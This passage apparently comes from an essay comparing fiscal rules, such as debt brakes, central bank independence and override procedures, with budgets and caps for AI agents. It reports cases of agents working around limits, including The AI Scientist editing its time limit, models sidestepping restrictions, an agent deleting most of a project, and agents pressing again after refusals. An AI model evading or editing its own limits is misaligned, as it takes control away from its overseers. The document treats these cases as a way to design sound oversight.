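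Suppose a clean plant costs 100 and would save its owner 12 a year in tax for ten years, or 120 in total. If the government halves the tax after two years, the savings are 2 × 12 + 8 × 6 = 72, and the owner loses 28. A company that thinks this is likely will keep its old plant, even though both the company and the government would prefer a clean plant and a tax that stays high.

They propose handing the decision to an environmental policymaker who resembles Rogoff's strict central banker. Their *Credible carbon policy*, from the same year, proposes an energy or carbon agency for this purpose. The UK set up the Climate Change Committee in 2008 but gave it no tax to control.

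McGregor and colleagues think governments are unlikely to give up that much power. Deep emissions cuts may require much higher fuel prices, and a government that delegated them would lose control of a decision voters care about. They suggest the committee could control a carbon tax, and the government could return all the proceeds through cuts to other taxes or extra spending.

There is also a principled reason to leave the tax to politicians. A carbon tax affects how much people pay to heat their homes and drive to work, and voters can remove a government that divides these costs unfairly, but they can't remove an agency. This objection matters less for a drift cap, because the company has already chosen the limit and the auditor only applies it.

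### Do independent central banks keep inflation low?

The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 paper by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which compared 16 rich countries. Countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation between 1955 and 1988, and their economies grew no more slowly. This supports the idea that a government can hand over control of inflation without giving up growth.

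But a third factor could explain both independence and low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that banks and other lenders dislike inflation and lobby for policies that keep it down. Where lenders are powerful, a country may get both an independent central bank and low inflation, and the bank's independence may contribute little to keeping inflation low. Public opinion could have a similar effect. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and would probably have punished any government that let prices rise rapidly, whatever the central bank's legal status.

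Legal independence also predicts inflation poorly in some countries. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that it was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor, and inflation was higher where governments replaced them often. Causation may run both ways, because a government may dismiss a governor when inflation is already high.

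More recently, Carola Binder collected reports of political pressure on central banks and found, in a 2018 paper, that about 10% of the banks face it at any given time. Inflation tends to be higher and more persistent where they do. This is also a correlation, and the pressure may not cause the inflation, since governments probably pressure central banks most when the economy is in trouble.

Together, these studies give some reason to think independence helps, but they don't show that writing it into law is enough. The findings on governors suggest that, in a company, what happened to the last auditor who refused a manager's request is a better sign of an auditor's independence than the auditor's formal title.

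### A limit that the agent can edit

An AI agent may not need to persuade or replace the budget holder if it can change the limit itself. An early example is The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers to carry out machine-learning research, from proposing ideas and running experiments to writing the paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

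*AI Finds A Way* (2026) repeats the developers' account that the system had a two-hour budget and modified its "own execution script". But to people who compared the published screenshots with the released code, the changed lines looked like a timer inside the experiment file, which the system is supposed to edit. In the released version, a separate program runs the experiments and enforces the time limit. If so, the system changed something it had permission to change, and apparently nobody had told it that the timer was off limits. The screenshots seem to come from an earlier version of the code, so outsiders can't be sure.

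The accounts also differ on how well the developers had contained the system. The 2024 paper reports "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated the system's code from the rest of the computer, while the later account describes a controlled sandbox.

If the timer was in the experiment file, an agent trying to get a result could treat it as one more setting to adjust, without intending to evade control. Even then, there is reason to move the limit to a separate program that the agent can't edit, because it would work there whatever the agent's reasons are. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so such limits are still needed.

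### The irreversibility budget

For the purchasing agents described at the start, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler designed an account that the agents can't change. They call it an irreversibility budget because it counts losses that a company couldn't recover. A trusted program holds the account and checks each order before it goes out. The agents have no say in how much of the budget each order uses.

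The program charges each action for the loss that would remain after refunds, repairs and cancellations. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the program sets the charge at an amount the real loss will exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation, the average loss after recovery is 25% of an order's value, but the charge is 52%. A $15,000 order therefore costs the account $7,800, although the average loss on it would be $3,750.

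The program then checks the accounts of the agent, its project and the whole company. At each level, it adds the new charge c to the charges of earlier actions, whether these are complete or still pending, and compares the total with the budget B:

pending + completed + c ≤ B

If the total fits at all three levels, the program reserves the amount in all three accounts at once. Otherwise it refuses the order. For example, if the company's account stands at $245,000 out of $250,000, the program refuses the $15,000 order because it would exceed the limit, even if that agent has bought nothing all day. Reserving the money first also stops two agents from using the same remaining budget at the same moment. The program confirms the charge when the order is complete and releases the reserved amount if the order falls through.

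A person can still approve an action that would exceed B, but this never raises B. The person creates a separate allowance, and the program records the action for auditors and counts it against that allowance.

Raising the cap and granting a separate allowance for one action have different effects if plans change. Suppose the migration agent has used 58 of its 60 drift points and plans an action that would use 5. If the head of engineering raises the cap to 65 and the action turns out to be unnecessary, the agent has 7 points left for any other actions. If the agent instead has a separate allowance of 5 points for that one action, the allowance goes unused.

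The allowance still loosens the limit, because the total can exceed the original budget. In one version of the simulation, a person could approve up to 50 extra actions in each budget period. After a rush of orders, this restored activity to 93% of its usual level and added $75,000 of exposure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't count approved exposure as an overrun, so a company that used their method would need to report approved exposure alongside overruns.

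### Fifty agents and one account

For most of the simulated day, the agents buy independently, with a median order of about $15,000. During the price alert, which lasts 5% of the day, each agent is 100 times as likely to place an order at any moment. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran each arrangement 300 times and compared the losses with the company's tolerance of $250,000.

| Arrangement | Result |
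|---|---|
| Limits on single orders only | Every run exceeds the tolerance, by a factor of 2.4 on average |
| Shared budget equal to the tolerance | No run exceeds it |
| Shared budget of twice the tolerance | Up to 33% of runs exceed it |
| Charges set at half their true size | 32% of runs exceed it |
| All orders stop once observed losses reach the tolerance | Losses end 3% above it if the company sees them at once, and at 2.2 times the tolerance if it sees them late |

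The shared budget had a price, since it let through only 14% of the orders during the alert.

Doubling the budget and halving the charges have almost the same effect. At a charge of 52%, a $250,000 budget covers orders worth about $481,000, on which the company loses a quarter, or $120,000, on average, leaving plenty of room for bad luck. Either change lets the agents order twice as much, which raises the average loss to $240,000, so a slightly unlucky day takes the loss over the tolerance. Everyone can see that the budget has doubled, but halving the charges leaves the account looking healthy, so whoever sets the charges can loosen the limit without changing the budget.

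The company would notice sooner if charges were too high than if they were too low. When charges were four times their true size, the agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

Prices that are correct on average can also fail when many things go wrong together. When the event that made every agent buy also cut what the company could recover from 75% to 25% of an order's value, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the account still appeared to be in order. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the program detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the alert's length, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of a fifth, the adjustment was useless.

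This kind of correlation seems realistic. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined records of agents in public tests and found that the task largely determined which outside action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, and that agents in the same situation tended to do the same thing.

Renewing the budget creates another gap. When the researchers divided a long series of purchases among three budget periods, the account admitted 72% of it because each renewal made more budget available. It was hard to set a limit for a second account covering all three periods, and a fixed limit of one and a half times the tolerance either stopped business or made no difference. A migration with a new allowance each week would also need a total limit for all six weeks, and choosing that limit would take more care than copying the weekly figure.

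The simulation doesn't show that a company could set the right charges, or that the account would keep working if it ran on many computers and the connections between them failed. Assigning point values to drift may be harder still, because a company can compare the charge for an order with what it eventually loses, but it has no such record of loss for a skipped step. The auditor would have to check the point values against the damage that past departures caused.

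### Keeping the prices away from the budget

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies ideas from insurance to the same problem. It gives the agent a reserve of capital that shrinks as the agent takes risky actions. A fixed program sorts every action into one of seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders, and gives each class a safe alternative. If the charge for deleting a table exceeds the remaining reserve, for example, the program can record the proposed deletion without carrying it out. A large refund becomes a draft for a person to approve.

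Refunds and other payments below a set threshold go through without using the reserve. Chen's contract fixes that threshold in advance and doesn't let it rise with the reserve. If the threshold were 10% of the reserve, a manager who raised the reserve from $1,000 to $10,000 would also raise the threshold from $100 to $1,000, and $900 refunds would no longer use the reserve. A fixed threshold would also suit a drift cap, so that raising the total never makes a skipped backup check count as a minor departure. A company would still want a separate limit on small payments, since a thousand refunds of $90 come to $90,000.

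Chen compared databases, customer refunds and records of agents doing retail and airline work. The reserve needed to permit half of the agents' risky actions was 22 times larger in the most demanding setting than in the least demanding one. A company therefore can't reuse a budget that works for one kind of job on another.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* addresses rare disasters that average costs can hide in multi-step tasks. Before an action, its program samples several possible outcomes and gives the worst ones more weight. It allows the action only if this weighted cost fits within the remaining budget, which all the steps share.

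Suppose the migration agent has 6 points left and is considering a quick way to merge two tables. In nine of ten sampled outcomes the merge uses 1 point, and in the tenth it scrambles the records and uses 25. The average is 3.4 points, which is within the remaining budget. But the two worst outcomes average 13, so a check based only on those two would reject the merge. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* puts increasing weight on the worst cases, which would raise the result further. One weakness is that a language model supplies part of the estimate of how many points an action will use, so the limit depends on that model's judgement as well as on fixed rules.

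When an agent passes work to other agents, its budget must cover their work too. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) allow a budget to shrink but never grow when one agent delegates to another. If each helper got a fresh allowance, an agent with 6 points left could get around the cap by starting ten helpers. Their system also encourages an agent to save usable work, such as a draft or a checkpoint, before it has used too much of its budget. This makes a refusal easier to uphold, because the agent can stop without losing all its work.

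### Who can pressure or replace the holder

The agent can pressure the holder by asking again. In Chen's tests with a live database, the program prevented losses with all three AI models when their budgets were small, but the models differed in how many further risky actions they proposed after a refusal. A tired human reviewer may eventually approve a repeated request that a fixed program would refuse every time, so a company that uses a human reviewer should limit how often the agent can appeal.

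Pressure can also come from friendly contact. McGregor and colleagues warn that regulators who deal with an industry every day may come to share its point of view. An auditor who sits with the migration team for six weeks might begin to share its worries about the launch date. Paying the auditor for results could make things worse, because a bonus for finishing on time would reward raising the budget, and a bonus for low drift would reward leaving departures out of the account.

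Replacing the holder is the most direct way to change a decision, and the US Supreme Court made this much easier in June 2026. *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without giving a reason. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The court upheld the law that lets a president remove a Fed governor only for cause, according to *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

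The exception passed by five votes to four. President Trump, who wants much lower interest rates, had tried to dismiss the Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The court let her stay while she challenges the dismissal, but Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the president could try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. If he succeeds, he could appoint a replacement and gain a majority on the Fed's board. The Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, but ended it in April.

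The court's majority held that protecting agency heads from dismissal violates the constitutional separation of powers. The concern behind this is real, since an unelected holder whom nobody can remove may be careless or wrong. The Cook case also shows that when a holder can be removed for cause, someone who dislikes the holder's decisions can go looking for a cause.

Advisers are easier to remove because they have fewer legal protections. The Climate Change Act created the Climate Change Committee and requires the carbon budgets it advises on. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next election, according to *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025).

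A company could protect its auditor by having the auditor report to the board and serve a fixed term longer than any single job. The head of engineering would still need a way to challenge a mistaken charge, for example if the auditor counted the same skipped step twice. A third person could settle such disputes by looking only at what the agent did, and would have no power to change the cap.

If the budget holder is a program, the company also has to control who can change its settings. An engineer on the migration team who had the administrator password could cut every charge by half. The program would still enforce the cap, but the team could take twice as many actions with the remaining budget. The auditor should hold that password and keep a dated copy of the price list somewhere the team can't reach.

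## Making a raise costly to approve

An auditor can stop an AI agent when it reaches its cap of 60 drift points, but someone at the company can still raise the cap to 80. The company can make that decision harder by requiring more votes, a second signature, a waiting period or a published explanation. It can also limit how much one decision can raise the cap. These measures also slow down justified raises.

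| Cost | Example for the migration | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger majority | Four of five directors must agree | All five want the launch to go ahead |
| Second approver | The customer who owns the data must also sign | The customer would lose as much as the company if the job stopped |
| Delay | The raise takes effect after two days | Two days of waiting do damage of their own |
| Public justification | The head of engineering publishes the reason and the new total | Nobody reads it |
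| Limit on size | No raise may exceed 10 points | The team keeps asking for another 10 |

### Overrides that need the voter's consent

*Optimal Fiscal Limits* (Coate, 2014) reports that thirty American states limit their own taxes or spending. Every limit has an override procedure, typically a supermajority vote in the legislature or a referendum.

Coate models this with one voter and one politician. The voter sets a spending limit before knowing how much public spending they will want. The politician, who may prefer more spending than the voter, can spend anything up to the limit but needs the voter's approval to exceed it. The voter's loss is the gap between actual spending and the amount they want.

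Suppose the limit is 100 and the voter turns out to want 110. If the voter rejects an override, spending will be 10 too low. A politician who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore propose 120. The voter has no reason to refuse, but ends up no better off than under the limit, because spending is now 10 too high.

In *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides*, Coate and Milton (2019) study a tax limit of this kind and show that the citizen can gain if the constitution also limits what the politician may propose. To extend the example to this case, suppose that no override may take spending above 110 and that the voter is equally likely to want 110 or 130.

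| Politician | Voter wants | Any override allowed | Overrides up to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as much as possible | 110 | 120 (10 too high) | 110 (exactly right) |
| Wants as much as possible | 130 | 160 (30 too high) | 110 (20 too low) |
| Wants 5 more than the voter | 110 | 115 (5 too high) | 110 (exactly right) |
| Wants 5 more than the voter | 130 | 135 (5 too high) | 110 (20 too low) |

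Limiting overrides halves the average error from 20 to 10 with the first politician but doubles it from 5 to 10 with the second. A limit on the size of a raise therefore helps most when the people asking for it want far more than the people approving it do.

In the migration, the agent's team requests the raise. If the right total turns out to be 70 points, the team could ask for 80 and present the choice as 80 or no raise. A limit of 10 points per raise would prevent this. The company could also let the head of engineering approve a different number, which would remove the advantage of a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

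What happens after a raise also matters. Coate describes three arrangements for tax rates in US states. In some places the higher rate becomes the new limit, in others the old limit returns the next period, and in others politicians must propose how long the higher rate will last. If the company raises the cap to 70 for a difficult migration, the cap should return to 60 for the next job unless someone makes a separate case for more.

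### Why a rule that can be waived still matters

Piguillem and Riboni (2020) argue in *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips* that even a limit politicians can waive by agreement has an effect, because it determines what happens if they don't agree.

In the model, two parties alternate in power and prefer different kinds of public spending. The governing party may lose the next election, so it would rather borrow and spend on its own projects now than leave money for its rival. A fiscal rule limits total spending, but the government can exceed the limit if the opposition consents. If the opposition refuses, the government can spend as it likes within the limit.

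Suppose the government wants to borrow 40, and repaying the debt will later take 20 from each party's projects. If the government could act alone, it would spend all 40 on its own projects and lose only 20 later. When the opposition must approve the loan, it will agree only if at least 20 goes to its projects. The government then gets at most 20 now and gives up 20 later, so borrowing is much less attractive.

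Buying the opposition's consent can also raise spending, because the government has to pay for both parties' projects. But a government that expects a share of future spending even after losing power has more reason to save money for later. Piguillem and Riboni find that, under some conditions, the restraining effects are stronger and debt grows more slowly.

In the model, a balanced-budget rule even works better if the parties can waive it. A rule with no waiver would end the excess borrowing, but the government would no longer need to share anything with the opposition. Spending would swing between the parties' projects whenever power changed hands, which does more harm in the model than the extra debt.

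The best default depends on whether the parties want similar things. If they want opposite things, a harsh default such as a government shutdown strengthens the opposition, because money that the government can't spend now will still be there if the opposition takes office. If they want similar things, a balanced budget is a better default, because the opposition would rather let the government spend as it likes than suffer a shutdown, and so would readily consent.

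This is a reason for a company to choose a second approver with different interests. The customer who owns the data, for example, might agree to 15 more points only if the agent makes a full backup first. But if refusing would leave half the customer's records in each system, the customer will approve the raise without asking for anything. The second approver therefore needs a safe stopping point as much as the first does.

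### How large a majority

Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, use a similar two-party model to ask how many votes it should take to suspend a spending rule. They reject a simple majority because the governing party always has one, so the rule would never restrain it. Japan comes close to this situation. Its Public Finance Act forbids borrowing to cover ordinary deficits, but parliament has repeatedly lifted the ban with special laws that need only a simple majority.

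They also reject unanimity. Voters' wishes change, and Arawatari and Ono want a government with very broad support to be able to respond. Their measure of social welfare counts each party's interests in proportion to its supporters. Suppose that suspending the rule is worth G to each government supporter and costs each opposition supporter L. If a share p of people support the government, suspension benefits society when

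pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold should be 75%.

The same formula helps explain two of their other results. A looser spending rule already lets the government do most of what it wants, so suspending the rule gains its supporters very little, while the opposition still loses from the extra debt. If G falls to 0.2 and L to 1.8, for example, the threshold rises to 90%. More existing debt calls for a stricter spending rule but doesn't change the best voting threshold for suspending it, because debt shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Halving both G and L, for example, leaves the threshold at 75%.

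A less intuitive result is that the threshold should be lower if the parties disagree more strongly. This follows from giving the government's supporters more weight because there are more of them, which someone mainly worried about protecting minorities would probably reject.

The model's exact number is unreliable. The model assumes that every split of the seats is equally likely, so a single party would win two-thirds or more in two elections out of three, which rarely happens in practice. The model also leaves out emergencies such as pandemics, which are the usual reason for suspending a rule.

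The result on existing debt is still useful for a drift cap. When the agent has used 58 of its 60 points, the head of engineering might suggest skipping the customer's signature because the job is nearly finished. But if the company decided at the start that raising the cap requires two signatures, being close to the cap is no reason to accept only one.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany wrote its debt brake into the constitution in 2009. It limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35% of national output. *Germany at a crossroads*, a campaign page from P4NE, explains that changing the rule takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. Suspending it in an emergency takes only a majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower chamber.

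The government first tried to avoid the limit without changing the constitution. It had not used €60 billion of the emergency borrowing it was allowed during the pandemic. In early 2022, parliament passed an ordinary budget law that moved these unused borrowing rights to a climate fund for use in later years. The Federal Constitutional Court voided the transfer in November 2023. It found that the government had not adequately linked the climate spending to the pandemic, and that the government could not save one year's emergency borrowing for later years.

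The ruling stopped the transfer, but the government could still easily get around the limit. It declared an emergency for 2023 after the fact, and parliament suspended the limit for that year. A two-thirds requirement offers little protection if a smaller majority can achieve much the same result by another procedure.

The government also sometimes found a two-thirds majority. In 2022, parliament exempted a €100 billion fund for the armed forces from the debt brake. *Will the German debt brake be further loosened?* (Solveen, 2025) describes a larger change in March 2025, when the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were preparing to govern together, loosened the brake with the support of the Greens. While in opposition, the Christian Democrats had brought the court case against the €60 billion transfer.

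The outgoing Bundestag voted on the amendment in its last weeks, after an election but before the new parliament met. The vote took place then because two parties outside this alliance, the far-right AfD and the Left, would together hold more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block an amendment. A two-thirds rule is easier to satisfy if the people who want the change can choose which parliament votes.

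Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, lists the main changes:

- The federal states, which previously had to balance their budgets, may now also run a deficit of 0.35% of national output.
- A special fund may borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate protection.
- Defence spending above 1% of national output no longer counts toward the limit.

The special fund alone averages about €42 billion a year, nearly three times the roughly €15 billion that the original federal limit allowed. The defence exemption has no upper limit. If Germany spent 3% of national output on defence, it could borrow 2% of output for defence alone, almost six times the original limit.

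The Greens used their votes much as Piguillem and Riboni's model predicts. In return for their support, they secured €100 billion of the special fund for climate spending. The deal changed what the money was for but did not make the loosening smaller.

There was a serious case for the amendment, because Russia was at war with Ukraine and Germany could no longer be sure of American military support. In its *Public finances Monthly Report* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, calls a temporary increase in borrowing for defence and infrastructure reasonable, given the country's fairly low debt. But it finds that the government also uses the special loans to close gaps in the ordinary budget. It expects the deficit to grow from 2.8% of national output in 2025 to about 5% by 2028. According to the Bundesbank's *Outlook for public finances based on the three-stage approach*, the new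 rules could allow debt to reach almost 90% of national output by 2040, up from 63.5% in 2025.

The government then planned a more lasting reform. Its coalition agreement, quoted in Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner's *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse* (2025), promised an expert commission and legislation by the end of 2025. The commission first met that September. By April 2026 its members had found no common ground, according to a newspaper report cited by Reuters in *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* (2026). n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the finance minister was due to receive three competing proposals in July. The governing parties disagreed too, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026). In August the Bundesbank was still waiting for the commission's report.

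The two-thirds requirement now makes the looser rule hard to tighten. The Bundesbank wants to phase out the defence exemption from 2030 and require proof that infrastructure loans pay for additional investment. Both changes would need the same majority as the loosening did, and that majority is now harder to find. A company can avoid this problem by making only raises hard to approve. If four of five directors must agree to raise a drift cap from 60 to 80, one director or the auditor should be able to bring it back to 60.

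### What happens when a rule binds less tightly

Italy provides better evidence of the effects of relaxing a fiscal rule, because it relaxed one for only some towns. In 1999 the national government restricted the deficits of all towns. From 2001, it exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. The economists Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just below that size with towns just above it, before and after the change. They needed the comparison over time because mayors' pay also rises at 5,000 inhabitants, and higher pay might attract different candidates.

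They found that the exempted towns moved from roughly balanced budgets to deficits of about 2% of their total budget, mostly because they charged lower taxes. The effect was larger where the mayor could run for re-election. This is good evidence that the rule had restrained towns of about this size, although large cities might have reacted differently. The result doesn't show that the extra deficits were harmful, since some of these towns may have had good reasons to borrow.

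Zareh Asatryan, César Castellón and Thomas Stratmann studied rules that are harder to change. Using records that go back to the nineteenth century, they compared changes in countries that wrote a balanced-budget rule into their constitutions with changes in countries that didn't. Public debt fell by about 11 percentage points of national output on average after a country adopted the rule, mainly through lower spending. However, a country may adopt such a rule because its voters have already turned against debt, in which case debt might have fallen anyway.

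Neither study isolates the effect of making an exception harder to approve. The Italian towns gained a full exemption without having to ask for one, and the constitutional rules differed in content as well as in how hard they were to amend. The evidence supports having a binding rule more strongly than it supports requiring any particular majority to waive it.

### Approval by one click

The easiest way to approve something is to click a button, and many AI coding agents ask their users to do this before running a command or changing a file. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that the agents often made users choose between frequent requests and automatic review by an AI model, which gave users little insight or control.

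Frequent approval requests can wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting documents or leaking passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, for instance by showing a harmless-looking command without its effect on files. Six involved both problems.

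People publish such reports when something goes wrong, so the figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. But one report illustrates how a temporary exception can outlast its purpose. A user switched off an agent's protection against deleting files to let it remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the permission had expired once the duplicates were gone, the later deletion would have needed a new decision.

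*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

| How practitioners handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

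People could choose more than one answer, and they may have overstated how careful they are. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using a fast agent. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has just approved dozens of harmless requests is badly prepared to notice a harmful one. In Yan's experiment, described earlier, people also approved many actions they had said they didn't want.

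A cumulative cap can reduce the time spent on approvals. If the migration's supervisor had to approve all 2,000 steps at 30 seconds each, it would take almost 17 hours. With a cap of 60 drift points, the agent can proceed without asking until it needs more points. The company might face two requests for a raise, and could spend two hours on each and still save most of those 17 hours.

This works only if a request for a raise looks different from an ordinary prompt, because a button marked "add 15 points" would invite the same habit. The request should show the original cap, every earlier raise and the total now proposed, and the approver should have to write down a reason. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An agent's software should therefore never use someone's approval of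 the last five raises as grounds for granting later ones automatically.

Zhong and colleagues propose another way to ask people less often. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts or rejects them all in a final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. A migration could hold back changes to each group of tables in the same way. But a final review can't undo reading a password or emailing a customer, so the user can only refuse those actions beforehand.

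### When a raise is justified and urgent

A burdensome approval procedure does the most harm when a request is justified and urgent. In the earlier example, finishing the migration from 60 points was worth 64 to the company. Suppose a raise takes two days to approve. If each day of waiting loses the company 10, finishing is still worth 44. If customers are offline and each day loses the company 40, the wait loses it 80, more than finishing was worth.

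Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what share of requests are bad. Suppose waiting costs the company 20 per request and gives the approvers time to spot every bad raise, each of which would have cost it 60. The delay is worthwhile only if more than one request in three is bad.

Urgency also gives a second approver more power. If the company needs the customer's signature tonight, the customer can demand a discount unrelated to drift. In a committee that needs four votes out of five, two members can block a raise until they get a similarly unrelated concession.

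Asking earlier avoids much of this problem. If the agent must request a raise once it has used 45 points, the remaining 15 should last around ten days at the migration's planned rate of about 10 points a week, so a two-day delay need not interrupt the work. The approvers can also refuse without leaving a table half-moved, because the agent still has enough points to reverse the move.

An early request doesn't help if a disk fails at midnight and the repair needs 20 points before morning. The company could let the engineer on duty approve that repair alone, but then people could use the same shortcut by calling an ordinary delay an emergency, much as Germany's government could use an emergency declaration after losing in court.

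## Exceptions that are recorded and repaid

In an emergency such as the midnight disk failure, a company can allow the repair without raising the cap. It records the excess in a separate account and takes the same number of points off later jobs, so people have less reason to call an ordinary delay an emergency. Switzerland, the European Union and Germany all keep accounts like this for public budgets, but only Switzerland generally makes the government repay the whole excess.

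### Switzerland's two accounts

In 2001, 85% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional limit on federal spending known as the debt brake. The constitution already required the government to pay off its deficits, but according to the Swiss government's *The debt brake*, this rule was a "dead letter" in the 1990s, when federal debt rose sharply. Politicians agreed with the principle but found a reason to deviate from it each time. The debt brake, which took effect in 2003, added a yearly ceiling and a procedure for making up any excess.

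The formula for ordinary spending is

ceiling = k × expected receipts

where k is above 1 in a weak economy and below 1 in a boom. The government can therefore run a deficit in a recession but must run a surplus in a boom. For 2027, the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) puts k at 1.007, because it expects the economy to run 0.7% below capacity. That permits a deficit of 653 million Swiss francs (CHF), of which the budget uses 469 million.

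After the year ends, officials check actual spending against the ceiling. They charge any excess to the compensation account, and the government must make up the whole shortfall in later years.

Extraordinary spending, for example on a pandemic or a natural disaster, goes into a separate amortisation account. Parliament must approve it, and the government normally has six years to make up the shortfall, according to Swissinfo. Because the accounts are separate, a government can't pass off ordinary overspending as emergency spending without parliament's approval.

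### Repaying the pandemic debt

Switzerland made CHF 30 billion available during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the end of 2023, the amortisation account was CHF 27.2 billion in deficit, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration. The government had reduced its debt by about the same amount between 2003 and 2019.

Repaying this in six years would have taken about CHF 4.5 billion a year, or more than 5% of federal spending. Parliament extended the deadline to 2035 because it feared that spending cuts or tax rises on that scale would endanger the economic recovery. The government's proposal also allowed for four more years in special circumstances. The government planned to fund the repayments with central bank profits and money left over from each year's budget.

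Parliament could change the deadline with an ordinary law, because the constitution requires repayment only "in subsequent years" and leaves the details to legislation. The extension loosened the repayment schedule, since the government may now owe more in 2030 than the old deadline would have allowed. But the debt stayed on the account, whereas the US Congress reset its PAYGO scorecards to zero.

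Repayment has been slow. In 2024 the ordinary budget produced a surplus of CHF 1,321 million after adjusting for the state of the economy, and the amended law directed this toward the pandemic debt. New extraordinary spending, net of extraordinary receipts, offset CHF 897 million of it, so the deficit on the account fell by only CHF 424 million, to CHF 26.8 billion. Eliminating the deficit by the end of 2035 would take about CHF 2.4 billion a year. Even if a surplus as large as 2024's went entirely toward the debt every year, repayment would take about 20 years.

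Switzerland has treated some of the cost of housing Ukrainian refugees as extraordinary spending, including CHF 470 million in the 2026 budget, but from 2027 it will pay the full cost out of the ordinary budget. This is sensible for an exception that has lasted for years, because the government will then have to weigh the cost against other spending.

The compensation account had a credit of CHF 20 billion at the end of 2024. If parliament had set this against the pandemic debt, only about CHF 6.7 billion would have been left to repay. Alliance Sud, which campaigns on Swiss development policy, criticises the debt brake for forcing the government to reduce debt in good years instead of saving money for bad ones. But paying down debt saves interest and makes it easier to borrow in a crisis.

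The Swiss experience is encouraging, but the government acknowledges that steadily growing receipts made the rule easier to obey and that a long recession would seriously test it.

### The EU's control account

The European Union's budget rules of 2024 are a closer parallel to an AI agent carrying out an approved plan. Each government proposes a plan for four or five years, the European Commission assesses it, and the Council of national ministers sets the maximum growth in spending for each year. The limit applies to "net expenditure", which excludes interest, spending paid for by EU funds, one-off costs and the extra unemployment benefits that a recession brings. A government that raises taxes may spend correspondingly more.

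The Commission keeps a control account for each country. It enters a debit when spending grows faster than the plan allows and a credit when it grows more slowly:

deviation = (actual growth − permitted growth) × last year's spending

The code of conduct published by the Council of the EU gives an example in which a country's spending may grow by 2% a year. The country stays below this for three years and builds up a credit of 0.4 billion. In the fourth year its spending grows by 2.7% from 39.1 billion, which creates a debit of 0.7% of 39.1 billion, or about 0.27 billion. A smaller excess in the fifth year uses up the rest of the credit.

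The Commission must prepare a report on a country if its excess is more than 0.3% of national output in one year or 0.6% in total, its debt is above 60% of output, and its budget is not close to balance. The report can lead to an excessive deficit procedure, in which the Council sets a corrective path. In June 2026, the Commission judged Bulgaria, Croatia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands materially non-compliant for 2025. All five had debt below 60% of output, so the account did not trigger a report on any of them.

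The formula also misses some of the extra spending. Suppose a country may spend 100 every year, but spends 101 for three years and then returns to 100. The account shows a debit of 1 in the first year, nothing in the next two, because spending hasn't grown, and a credit of 1 in the fourth. The balance is back at zero, although the country has spent 3 more than planned. The account measures how far spending has risen above its planned level, so returning to that level clears the debit without recovering the extra money. An account of an AI agent's drift should instead add up every departure from the plan.

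### Starting again with a new plan

The control account goes back to zero when the Council approves a new spending path. The code of conduct lists four cases in which a country may or must revise its plan:

- the Council rejects the plan as inadequate
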